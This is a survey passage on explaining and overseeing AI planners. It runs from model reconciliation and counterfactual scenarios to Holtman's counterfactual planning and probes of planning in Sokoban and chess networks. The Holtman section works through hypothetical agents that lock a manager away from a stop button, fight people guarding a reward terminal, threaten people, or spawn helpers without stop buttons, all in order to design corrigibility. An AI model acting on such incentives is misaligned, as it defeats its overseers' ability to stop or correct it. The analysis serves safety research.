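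### When the overseer's model is different

Model restriction is a way to explore the planner's model, but a plan can also look wrong because the overseer has a different model of the same situation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a suggested change to the overseer's model that makes the plan optimal in that model.

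Suppose the missing item contains a lithium battery, which the post will not carry. The planner's model includes this rule, so its only options are a courier for £22 and a refund for £20, and the refund is optimal. The auditor does not know the rule and thinks the post would have cost £14. Telling the auditor the rule is enough to make the refund optimal in the auditor's model too.

*Model reconciliation* looks for the smallest such change. Let M be the auditor's model and M′ the model after the explanation. The program minimises |M′ Δ M|, the number of facts on which the two differ, subject to the plan being optimal in M′. If the auditor also believes that the courier charges £15 instead of £12, the explanation does not have to correct that error, because it does not affect which option is cheapest. But if the auditor believes the charge is £8, a resend by courier would seem to cost £18,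 and the explanation has to correct the charge too.

Several changes may tie for smallest. If the postal workers were also on strike, the program could mention either the strike or the battery rule. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value such formally equivalent explanations differently, so counting facts is not enough to choose between them.

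The method has two drawbacks for an auditor: it requires an estimate of what the auditor believes, which model restriction does not, and it assumes the planner's model is correct. If the battery rule were out of date, the method would pass the planner's mistake on to the auditor and make a bad plan look optimal. The auditor can guard against this by verifying the explanation, which reduces a disagreement about a whole plan to one or two facts that the auditor can look up.

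### A dimension one participant cannot represent

Both methods assume that the person and the planner share a vocabulary. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) studies what happens when participants in a plan cannot represent some of what the plan changes. The paper is purely theoretical and uses "counterfactual" to mean a forecast of what a move would lead to.

In the paper's main example, the state is a point in the plane. The team starts at (0, 0) and must reach (1, 0). Agent 1 can represent only the horizontal coordinate and agent 2 only the vertical one. Agent 1's only available move is tilted upwards by 20 degrees, so reaching the right horizontal position takes the team to (1, 0.364). Agent 2 then sees an error in the vertical coordinate and moves straight down by 0.364, which completes the task. From agent 2's point of view, the vertical coordinate went from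 0 to 0.364 and back to 0, so the plan appears to have achieved nothing.

Whether agent 2 will take part depends on what it has to understand. The model measures how interpretable a change v is to agent j as

I_j(v) = ‖P_j v‖² / ‖v‖²

where P_j v is the part of v that agent j can represent. In this example an agent agrees to a step only if the value is at least 0.8. Under *memoryless* consent, the agent considers only the direction of the next step. Agent 2's downward step is entirely vertical and scores 1, so it agrees. Under *audited* consent, the agent considers the total change since the start. After agent 2's step that would be (1, 0), which is entirely horizontal and scores 0, so it refuses.

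Amornbunchornvej proves that no other plan in the model avoids the problem, which makes the example "audited-unsolvable". The term means that no plan can succeed if every agent needed for a step must find the cumulative result interpretable. It does not mean that an auditor rejected a finished plan.

Audited consent is not always the stricter rule either. In a second example, agent 1's help is needed for a vertical step of 0.3 after a horizontal step of 1. For agent 1, the vertical step alone scores 0, but the total change, (1, 0.3), scores about 0.92. Agent 1 therefore refuses under memoryless consent and agrees under audited consent.

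The result suggests a limit on how much reconciliation can help someone overseeing a planner. Auditors can be told facts they lack, but if they have no concept of legal liability, for example, they cannot check a plan whose whole benefit is to reduce it. Amornbunchornvej also proves that if success depends on a dimension nobody on the team can represent, nobody can certify that the task is complete, even if it is.

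### Changing the planning problem itself

An overseer may also want to know what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. Pozanco and colleagues classify methods for answering such questions by which part of the planning task they change (the fluents, actions, initial state or goal) and by why, when and how they change it.

| Part changed | Uses in the literature | An example in the shop |
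|---|---|---|
| F, fluents | planning with objects that did not exist before, such as an extra truck | add a pickup locker |
| A, actions | making an impossible task possible; making a given plan optimal; hiding or revealing an agent's goal; blocking every plan | let the post carry batteries |
| I, initial state | explaining why no plan exists; finding facts to watch for because they would allow a better plan | give the agent the policy at the start |
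| G, goals | choosing which goals to pursue; replacing a goal during execution | require delivery of the goods |

Model reconciliation belongs in the second row because it usually changes actions' preconditions, effects or costs. Pozanco and colleagues found very few systems that combine even two kinds of change, and no systematic way to compare changes of different kinds. If a refund might have been avoided with a cheaper courier, a different policy or a more precise goal, current methods give an auditor little help in deciding which to change.

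The *counterfactual scenarios* of Gigante and colleagues allow more detailed questions, because the property an overseer asks for can concern the whole course of a plan as well as its end. They express properties in a temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". For example, the shop might want the agent never to give a refund before it has looked up the policy:

□(refunded → policy-known)

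An *existential* scenario is the smallest change to the task that allows at least one plan with this property. No change is needed here, because looking up the policy and then refunding already satisfies it. A *universal* scenario is the smallest change that leaves at least one plan possible and ensures that every possible plan has the property. This requires changing the task, because the agent can currently refund the customer without looking up the policy first.

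Changing one fluent in the initial state, so that *policy-known* is true from the start, is enough to ensure that no refund comes before the policy is known. The shop could also add *policy-known* to the preconditions of a refund. Changing the goal works less well because looking up the policy before or after the refund leads to the same final state. A new goal could prevent refunds from coming before the lookup only by ruling out refunds altogether.

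Gigante and colleagues do not allow changes to the effects of actions, partly because this would permit trivial answers, such as making the first action achieve the goal by itself. They also let users exclude implausible changes, such as a truck being in two places at once. For most versions of the problem, they prove that deciding whether a small enough change exists is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as finding a plan. For the one exception, a universal scenario that changes preconditions, they prove only a higher upper bound. These are worst-case results, and they do not test an implementation in the paper.

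### Explanations from an agent's own program

Some agents have a structure that makes contrastive questions easier to answer. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses among ready-made ways of achieving its goals according to what it currently believes. Programmers can represent these goals and the ways of achieving them as a tree in which some nodes require every child and others require choosing one. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the tree to produce explanations without planning again.

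In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen, from a colleague's office or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. A full explanation of why it did so has six items, including that the colleague, Ann, was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Explaining why it fetched its own card *instead of someone else's* takes only two items, that its own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it. The program leaves out of this contrastive explanation whatever the two options share, such as the goal of getting kitchen coffee. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same once full explanations exceeded ten items.

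Winikoff then tested the explanations on people, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Of the 161 responses, 104 remained after checks for attention and consistency. With contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full explanations. People preferred contrastive explanations in two of the six scenarios and full explanations in two others. One of the scenarios where they preferred full explanations compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, an alternative that participants may never have had in mind.

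Neither contrastive nor full explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two scenarios people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. The more serious limitation for auditing is that the study measured trust only in systems that were behaving properly, so it did not test whether contrastive explanations help people notice when a system is behaving improperly.

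In the basic method, if two options were available and the agent took one, the program reports that the agent preferred that one. An auditor who asks why the agent chose a refund would be told that it preferred refunds, which explains very little. Winikoff notes that programmers can add information about what each option achieves, which allows a more specific answer.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

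In a busy environment, an overseer may not know which alternatives are worth asking about. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the alternatives and tests them in a driving simulator. When a user asks why a car did something, the model can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle act differently from a chosen moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. It can query the simulator for up to ten rounds, reading the result of each, before it writes an explanation.

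In one scenario, a car changes lanes to the left after another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. A simulation without the second car shows whether the first would still have changed lanes, and so whether its decision depended on the second car. Another simulation keeps the first car in its lane to show what that alternative would have led to, including how much the car would have had to slow down.

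The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared the explanations with an expert's and scored them for correctness from 1 to 5. All five models scored higher with the simulator than without it, by between 0.23 and 0.64 points. The judge also predicted a car's goal more accurately when four of the models used the simulator. Its predictions of the car's next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

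These gains are probably somewhat inflated. For AXIS, the researchers reported the explanation from the round the judge scored highest, and no human participants rated the results. The failures may be more informative. The models mostly ignored irrational behavior by other drivers and never proposed simulating it. They also struggled with vehicles hidden from view. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better, but an explanation built this way can include only causes that were tested.

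CEMA, an earlier method from the same line of work, uses a probabilistic model of how the traffic will develop to identify the most important causes of an action, and does not need a language model to choose the tests. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that such a probabilistic model is not always available. For planners that maximise expected reward under uncertainty, Samer Nashed and colleagues rewrite the decision problem as a causal model and look for the variables, such as state features or rewards, that caused the planner to select its action. Their explanations give the causes of the decision, whereas model restriction describes the results of deciding differently.

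### What the planner considered

This difference leads to the main objection to answering questions with new plans, which is that the answers show which alternatives the model permits but not which ones the planner considered. Suppose the shop's agent follows the fixed rule about refunding cheap orders and has never compared a refund with a courier. If an auditor asks why it did not use a courier, model restriction will still produce a courier plan and report that it costs £2 more. The £2 difference is true of the model, but it had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

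Krarup and colleagues accept that, because their method works with any compatible planner, its explanations "cannot directly address questions the user might have about the planning process". In their results, a random question sometimes leads to a better plan than the original. The model had already permitted that plan, but the planner evidently had not found it the first time.

Defenders reply that people seldom need to know how the planner reached its plan. Fox and colleagues argue that retelling the steps of an algorithm does not explain a plan, and that "because it got me closer to the goal" is hardly an answer. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) proposes that a plan is justified if it is at least as good as what the user would have done. This is a reasonable standard for someone deciding whether to approve a plan. If the refund is cheaper than the courier,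 it matters little to the shop whether the agent chose it by careful comparison or by a crude rule.

The reply is much less useful when the overseer has to decide whether to trust the agent with the next complaint. A crude rule that gives the right answer today can give the wrong one after the courier halves its prices. To detect the rule, the auditor should change the price in the model and rerun the agent's full decision procedure, without forcing it to use the courier. If the courier's charge falls from £12 to £2, a resend costs £12 in total. An agent that compares costs should then no longer choose a £20 refund, while one that follows the rule will still refund the customer.

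## Planning inside a deliberately false model of the world

An auditor who changes the courier's price and reruns the planner briefly uses a false model to find out what a decision depended on. An agent can also plan with a false model all the time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes that designers build a model that differs from reality in a way they have chosen. The agent finds the best action in that model and performs it in the real world.

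Counterfactual planning is a proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at solving problems in general. Any goal people write for such a machine will probably be slightly wrong, so they need to be able to stop it or correct its goal. But a capable planner may calculate that it will achieve more if it prevents them from doing so. Counterfactual planning is a way to remove that incentive, and it requires the designer to write down exactly where the agent's model differs from reality.

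### Two diagrams

Holtman specifies an agent with two diagrams made of nodes and arrows. Each node stands for a quantity, the arrows into it show what it depends on, and a label above it gives the function that computes it. He introduces the notation with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. Replacing the red die's label with the number 6 in a copy of the diagram creates a counterfactual game, in which the red die always shows a six and everything else is unchanged. Holtman uses Pearl's mathematics to specify how to build an agent, while Pearl mainly uses it to interpret data.

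The *learning world* diagram shows the agent in its actual surroundings. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state through a function S, which nobody fully knows. The agent adds what it observes to a record, and a learning system turns the record into a prediction function L that approximates S.

The *planning world* diagram shows what the agent calculates with. It starts from the current state and uses L to predict what follows. Square nodes mark decisions, and diamond-shaped nodes mark rewards, which a reward function R computes at each step. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected utility:

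U = E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

E is the expected value, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent takes the best policy's first action in the real world, observes the result, and builds a new planning world for the next step.

An ordinary planner's planning world is as accurate as its learning allows. A designer turns the planner into a counterfactual one by adding, deleting or rerouting nodes and arrows in the second diagram. One of the simplest edits is to end the diagram after N steps. The agent then has no reason to start projects whose benefits come after step N, even though it will keep running past that point.

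### The stop button

To add an emergency stop button, Holtman gives the learning world an extra node for the agent's mode, which is either *go* or *stop*. Pressing the button permanently switches the mode to *stop*, in which the agent does nothing, whatever action its planner outputs.

Suppose the shop's agent settles ten complaints an hour, earns one point for each, and works a ten-hour day with γ = 1. It predicts a 50 per cent chance that a manager will press the button at the end of the first hour. It could spend that hour locking the manager out of the controls, but it would settle no complaints in the meantime. With an accurate model, the expected scores are:

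- keep working: 10 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 55
- lock the manager out: 0 + 90 = 90

An ordinary planner would therefore lock the manager out whenever it estimated the probability p of a press to be above one in nine, because 10 + 90(1 − p) is then less than 90.

The edit is to leave the mode out of the planning world. The manager in that world may still press the button, and the agent can still predict it, but the press does not affect what the agent can do next:

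- keep working: 10 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 100
- lock the manager out: 0 + 90 = 90

The chance of a press no longer affects the plan, and locking the manager out would only waste an hour, so the agent keeps working. If the manager does press the button, the agent stops, because the software that responds to the button runs without input from the planner.

The forecast of 100 is wrong; the shop should expect 55. But the agent can know about the button from the start. If the designer hid the button instead, they would have to worry about what a curious agent would do on finding it.

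Holtman adds two automatic interlocks, which he also leaves out of the planning world. One stops the agent after a fixed time, in case its overseers can no longer act. The other stops it if U, the utility it expects to achieve, rises above a limit. In the shop, a good day earns 100 points. A forecast of 5,000 would suggest that the agent had found a loophole in the scoring or a way to gain much more power than anyone intended. If the limit were 200, the agent would stop before taking the first step of that plan.

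### The input terminal

People may also want to correct an agent's goal without switching it off. In one of Holtman's examples, the owners want to make people happy but can only tell the agent to count smiles. When the agent starts giving people drugs that make them smile, the owners use an input terminal to send it a new reward function that excludes drug-induced smiles.

The terminal gives an ordinary planner a reason to interfere. Suppose the planner's current reward function counts new paperclips. It can make ten paperclips, or use the terminal to install a function that awards 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step whatever happens.

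| Action | Reward now | Next reward, ordinary planner | Next reward, edited planning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| install the huge function | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | at most 10 |

The ordinary planner installs the huge function. If people were guarding the terminal and the planner had only a 1 per cent chance of defeating them, its expected reward from fighting would still be 10⁹⁹⁹⁸, so it would fight.

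In the ordinary planning world, arrows run from each future terminal signal to the reward at that step. The edit replaces them with arrows from the signal the agent is receiving now to every reward, and deletes the arrows from the terminal signals to the agent's actions. The agent therefore plans as if its present reward function will apply forever, and it gains nothing by influencing later signals. When people send a new function, the next planning world uses that one instead, and the agent switches to it at once.

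For example, the shop's manager might decide that a refund should earn only half a point. An ordinary planner that predicted this could gain by delaying the manager. An agent using the edited model keeps valuing refunds at a full point until the update arrives, and then replans.

Holtman (2020) had already designed a terminal like this in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, by adding a balancing term to the reward function. The two designs produce the same behaviour, but the earlier one needed dense proofs to establish safety properties that are visible in the later design's diagram.

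### An oracle that assumes nobody is listening

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions about the future. If its designers reward it for accuracy, it may learn to give self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the shop asks how many complaints will be unanswered on Friday, and its staff tend to treat the forecast as a target. The oracle could then make almost any forecast come true by announcing it.

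In the planning world of Holtman's *counterfactual oracle*, the screen that shows the oracle's answers is always blank. The oracle looks for the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it, then displays that answer in the real world. For example, it might forecast that a shop will end the week with 40 unanswered complaints, and the shop might then call in extra staff and end with five. The forecast is useful because it prompts the shop to prevent most of that backlog.

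The learning system has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, which never happens in normal use. An earlier design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke deals with this by occasionally withholding a real answer. Holtman suggests the system could also learn from occasions when people saw the answer to an unrelated question. Neither method helps much if people who see a blank screen routinely consult a second oracle, because the first oracle then forecasts a world in which they acted on the second one's advice.

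### What a reviewer can read

The differences between the real world and these planning worlds fit in a small table:

| Mechanism | In the real world | In the planning world |
|---|---|---|
| short horizon | the agent keeps running | the future ends after N steps |
| stop button | a press stops the agent | a press does not affect the agent |
| input terminal | people can replace the reward function | the present function applies forever |
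| oracle | people read the answer | the screen is blank |

A reviewer can also check what each edit achieves. Holtman calls an agent *indifferent* to a node if changing how that node gets its value never changes U. To test for this, the reviewer can look in the diagram for a path of arrows from a decision through the node to a reward. If there is none, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing the node. In the unedited terminal design, such a path runs from the agent's action through the future signal to a future reward. The reviewer can confirm that the edit breaks this path without understanding L, which may be an opaque neural network.

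But L is opaque, which also limits what the reviewer can learn. A truth maintenance system lists the assumptions behind each conclusion, whereas the states in a learned planning world may be almost unreadable apart from some predicted sensor readings. The reviewer knows which falsehood the agent plans with, but may not know which branches it compared or why it preferred one.

The readable parts can still be useful. Holtman proposes surrounding the agent's computer with sensors that detect intruders, and having the safety system add up the predicted probabilities of a breach between, say, steps 50 and 500. A high total would warn overseers before the agent acted. But they would have to interpret such forecasts with the edit in mind. An auditor who did not know about the edit might see the forecast of 100 settled complaints and conclude that the agent was bad at predicting its own work.

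### Can the edit be made in a learned model?

In February 2021 Holtman presented the approach in a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The series index, *Counterfactual Planning* (Holtman 2021), shows 20 replies to the post on the different meanings of *corrigibility* (roughly, an agent's readiness to let people correct it) and six in total to the other four.

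One commenter doubted that a designer could find and delete the idea "I get turned off" in a learned model. The model might represent the idea in four unconnected ways, or rederive it after the designer had removed it. Holtman replied that nobody needs to find it. The designer writes the outer structure of the planning world by hand, and the learning system supplies only L, which predicts how the surroundings respond to actions. The part that stops the agent belongs to the outer structure, so the designer can leave it out.

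This works only if L has learned how the surroundings respond to the agent's *actions*. Suppose that in every recorded case the agent did nothing after a press, and no more complaints were settled. The record fits two explanations. Complaints may stay unsettled because the agent does nothing, or they may stay unsettled after a press whatever the agent does. Under the second explanation, the stop button would work again in the planning world. Even a partial error could matter. If L wrongly predicted that a press would halve the agent's output, the expected score for continuing to work would be 10 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 45 = 77.5, and locking the manager out would again look better, at 90.

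Holtman expects that good learning systems will usually avoid such errors, because they favour compact explanations and because random exploration shows what their actions do. But a stopped agent does not explore, so a designer would be wise to test this particular prediction in a simulator.

The method is also easiest to apply to simple signals. Another critic, discussing a related design, asked how an agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that it should stop in either case, and that an occasional accidental stop is acceptable. That is sensible for a button, but a designer who wanted the agent to stop whenever the staff objected would need some way to recognise objections, and the diagram does not provide one.

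### Acting on a known falsehood

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AGI, doubts that an agent will keep basing its plans on a falsehood as it becomes more capable. He compares the idea to building an AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He suspects that if such an AI became much more intelligent, it would start to act in important ways as if the answer were 4. He also points out that an agent that assumes its button will never be pressed tends to redesign itself without the button, which it considers useless.

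Holtman replied that the falsehood in his design is much narrower than an error in arithmetic, because it concerns only the software that chooses the agent's actions. The learning system can be right about everything outside that software. An agent may be able to learn how its own software works, but the designer can prevent it from using that knowledge in planning.

This is a good reply for an agent with a fixed planning procedure built around a learned model. It is less convincing for an agent whose planning emerges from training, because that agent may have no separate planning world to edit. Holtman notes that his designs fit most naturally with systems that learn to predict and then plan with their predictions. In theory, a designer could train other systems to imitate a counterfactual planner, but the training might take impractically long.

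A false model can also cause practical problems. The shop's agent might tell 50 customers in the morning that their replacements are on the way, but plan to mail them in the afternoon. If the manager stops the agent after an hour, nobody receives anything. Holtman mentions that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown policy instead of doing nothing. Such a policy could hand the unfinished orders to a person.

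### Incentives that survive by other routes

The edit removes the agent's direct incentive to control the button, but the agent can still have indirect ones. Holtman imagines an agent that threatens people to make them produce paperclips. The people in its planning world behave as real people would, so threats work better there if the agent first blocks access to the button. This plan is unattractive if the agent predicts that overseers would always reach the button before they could be blocked. Otherwise it may be the best plan in the planning world, and the agent will try it in the real world unless the limit on U stops the agent first.

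People in the planning world may also react to the falsehood. In simulations of the input terminal, they sometimes attacked the agent because their terminal did not work. In the shop, the agent might similarly predict that a manager who presses the button without effect will cut the power. Continuing to work then scores 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55, while spending the first hour securing the power supply scores 90. These scores are the same as in the accurate model, but the agent now has a reason to protect the power supply.

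A designer could deter conflict by giving the people in the planning world imaginary weapons or allies, but Holtman warns that this may make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous. An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. He proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby.

Holtman concludes that no technique can eliminate the risk, and recommends several independent safeguards. His 2021 paper reports no new experiments, so it does not measure how often indirect incentives would arise in a capable agent. He also leaves unsolved the problem that an agent might build a second agent to help with its work. The first agent would have no reason to give its helper a stop button, since buttons do nothing useful in its planning world, and the helper could keep running after people had stopped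 the first agent.

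## Reading plans from the activations of game-playing networks

Holtman's edits do not suit a network that learns to plan during training, and such a network's activations are not designed to be readable. Several research teams argue that an overseer can still recover the network's branches by finding where it stores its plans and what makes them change. Their best evidence comes from Sokoban and chess, where anyone who knows the rules can check whether a recovered plan would work.

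### A planner that nobody programmed

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The standard puzzles have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

Researchers have mostly studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it receives rewards for its actions but no world model to plan with. In the usual setup, it earns 10 points for solving a puzzle and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step.

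The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. A *channel* is the map that one of these numbers forms across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can keep improving a plan while it plays.

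The DRC behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six extra steps of computation before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step lowers its score. When the researchers made it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared, so the agent seems to circle to gain time. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so researchers examined the network's activations.

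### Arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them.

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe is linear and reads only the 32 numbers g that one layer holds for the square. It has a list of 32 learned weights, w_k, for each answer k. With 160 weights in total, it is too small to work out a route by itself. Probes that read the board instead of the network's activations did far worse.

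When the researchers drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Early in a game, these routes often made up a complete solution. They contained mistakes, but more in the agent's own movements than in the pushes.

The arrows also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one puzzle, they first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target. Over the next few ticks, they shifted to a longer route that avoided the corridor. An overseer watching the probe would have seen the unchosen route appear and then vanish before the agent acted on it.

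In another test, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the agent's first step. In all five examples they show, the arrows changed to a route around the wall. When the researchers removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the arrows changed to that route in three examples and didn't change in two. These examples are illustrations, not success rates, but they suggest the network may be better at replanning when its route is blocked than when a shorter one opens up.

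To find out whether the arrows influenced behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. It normally took the short one. They then added the probe's own weights to the activations,

g ← g + w_k

using the weights for "never" on squares of the short path and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. The agent now solved the puzzle by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when the researchers added random weights. In 200 similar puzzles with a short and a long route for a *box*, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent.

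These puzzles were simple and purpose-built. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a test on 24,000 data points from difficult puzzles. Changing a box's arrow changed the push as intended 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the puzzle. For the agent's own arrows, the figures were only 7 and 21 per cent. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of routes for boxes, with the agent's walking fitted around them. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

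### How a route grows and disappears

A probe can recover a plan without showing how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also examined the network's weights. They found that many channels already map the direction of planned moves at each square, so a reader does not need a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as *path channels*. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead.

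The network builds a route in four stages:

1. **Start.** It raises the values in path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extend.** *Plan-extension kernels*, which are small grids of weights, copy a high value from one square to the next. They extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two meet. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
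3. **Prune.** Obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels spread these back along the route and erase its last few squares, which gives another route a chance to grow.
4. **Choose.** Where short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the others. A small lead grows until only one direction is left. The researchers call this *winner-takes-all*.

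The pruning stage serves the same purpose as backtracking in an ordinary search program. In one large puzzle, a route growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the route and weakened it, and a route through the other turning at the junction replaced it. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

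They also tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. They erased the information a channel kept from the previous step but let the network recompute the channel's value from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels in this way cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

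In a further test, they edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| box path channels | 86.3% |
| agent path channels | 53.2% |
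| box arrows, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| agent arrows, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The path channels give better control over the agent than the probes, probably because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Channels that hold only the next action score highest, but an overseer who wants to know what else the agent might have done has to use the path channels, which give good but less complete control.

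### Are there ever two plans at once?

Bush and colleagues describe the DRC as extending several plans in parallel. In their examples, arrows extend backward from two targets during the same tick. However, most of these routes are for different boxes, and the agent needs all of them to solve the puzzle. Such routes are parts of the same branch, because a branch is a whole course of action. Similarly, looking up the policy and then giving a refund is one plan for the shop. Two routes for the same box would be alternatives, because the agent can push the box along only one of them.

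Some of their other examples come closer. The arrows may lead two boxes to the same target for a few ticks before one box gets a new destination. Only one box can end up there, so the map contains a conflict, but it could be a single faulty plan being corrected.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the network replace one plan with another but found no evidence that it represented rival plans at the same time or compared their values. They could not train a probe to read the value of a plan. The thinking time a puzzle needed also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines when solving it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

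The probes may have missed some competing plans. Both teams trained them on labels that gave each square a single direction, taken from what the agent went on to do, so the probes learned to predict the plan the agent followed. If a rejected route crossed the same square in another direction, it would appear as a probe error, if at all.

Path channels do not have this problem, because each direction has its own channels. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues built a puzzle in which one box had two equally good routes: down then right, or right then down. Both routes were visible in the channels by the second tick. Four ticks later, one had suppressed the other at the box's square. In a similar puzzle, the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the network can represent rival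 plans at the same time, at least briefly and in a puzzle designed to produce them.

It is less clear that the network compares the plans' values. The researchers liken the activations to a value estimate, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But when they inserted two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing, the network chose the longer one, although every extra step lowers the score. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to favour the route that connects first and most strongly. This is usually the shorter one, because routes grow a square at a time.

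An auditor therefore cannot treat the strength of a route as the network's estimate of its cost. The rival routes also share the same channels and weaken each other directly, and the network has nothing like the labels in de Kleer's system, which record the assumptions behind each conclusion. If two routes cross, a reader has to use the shape of the arrows to work out which belong together. The losing route disappears within a few ticks, so activations recorded when the network acts would probably not contain it.

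### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search program, which explicitly explores possible continuations. The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass, and it plays strongly even without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer with a set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether the policy network works out future moves internally. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Given the square where the player's first move would land, a probe predicted with 92 per cent accuracy where the player's next move, after the opponent's reply, would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

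The researchers then used activation patching to test how much each square influenced the network's choice of move. They replaced the activations at one square at a time with those from a slightly changed position that had a different best move. At the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive unrelated square had an average effect of only 0.55. They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, where the network needs it to choose the current move.

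This shows look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, and they chose difficult positions where it had found the right answer. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. By the seventh move, the probe did poorly, though still better than on a random network. The results also depended heavily on the type of position, such as whether it led to checkmate.

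Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Damaging one line by patching the square of its third move often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if it used the later moves of both lines to decide. In some of these positions, the component that carries information backwards did so independently for each line. This is better evidence of separate branches than anything in the Sokoban studies, although the pattern was less clear in positions with several possible checkmates. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

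### When the plan does not decide the move

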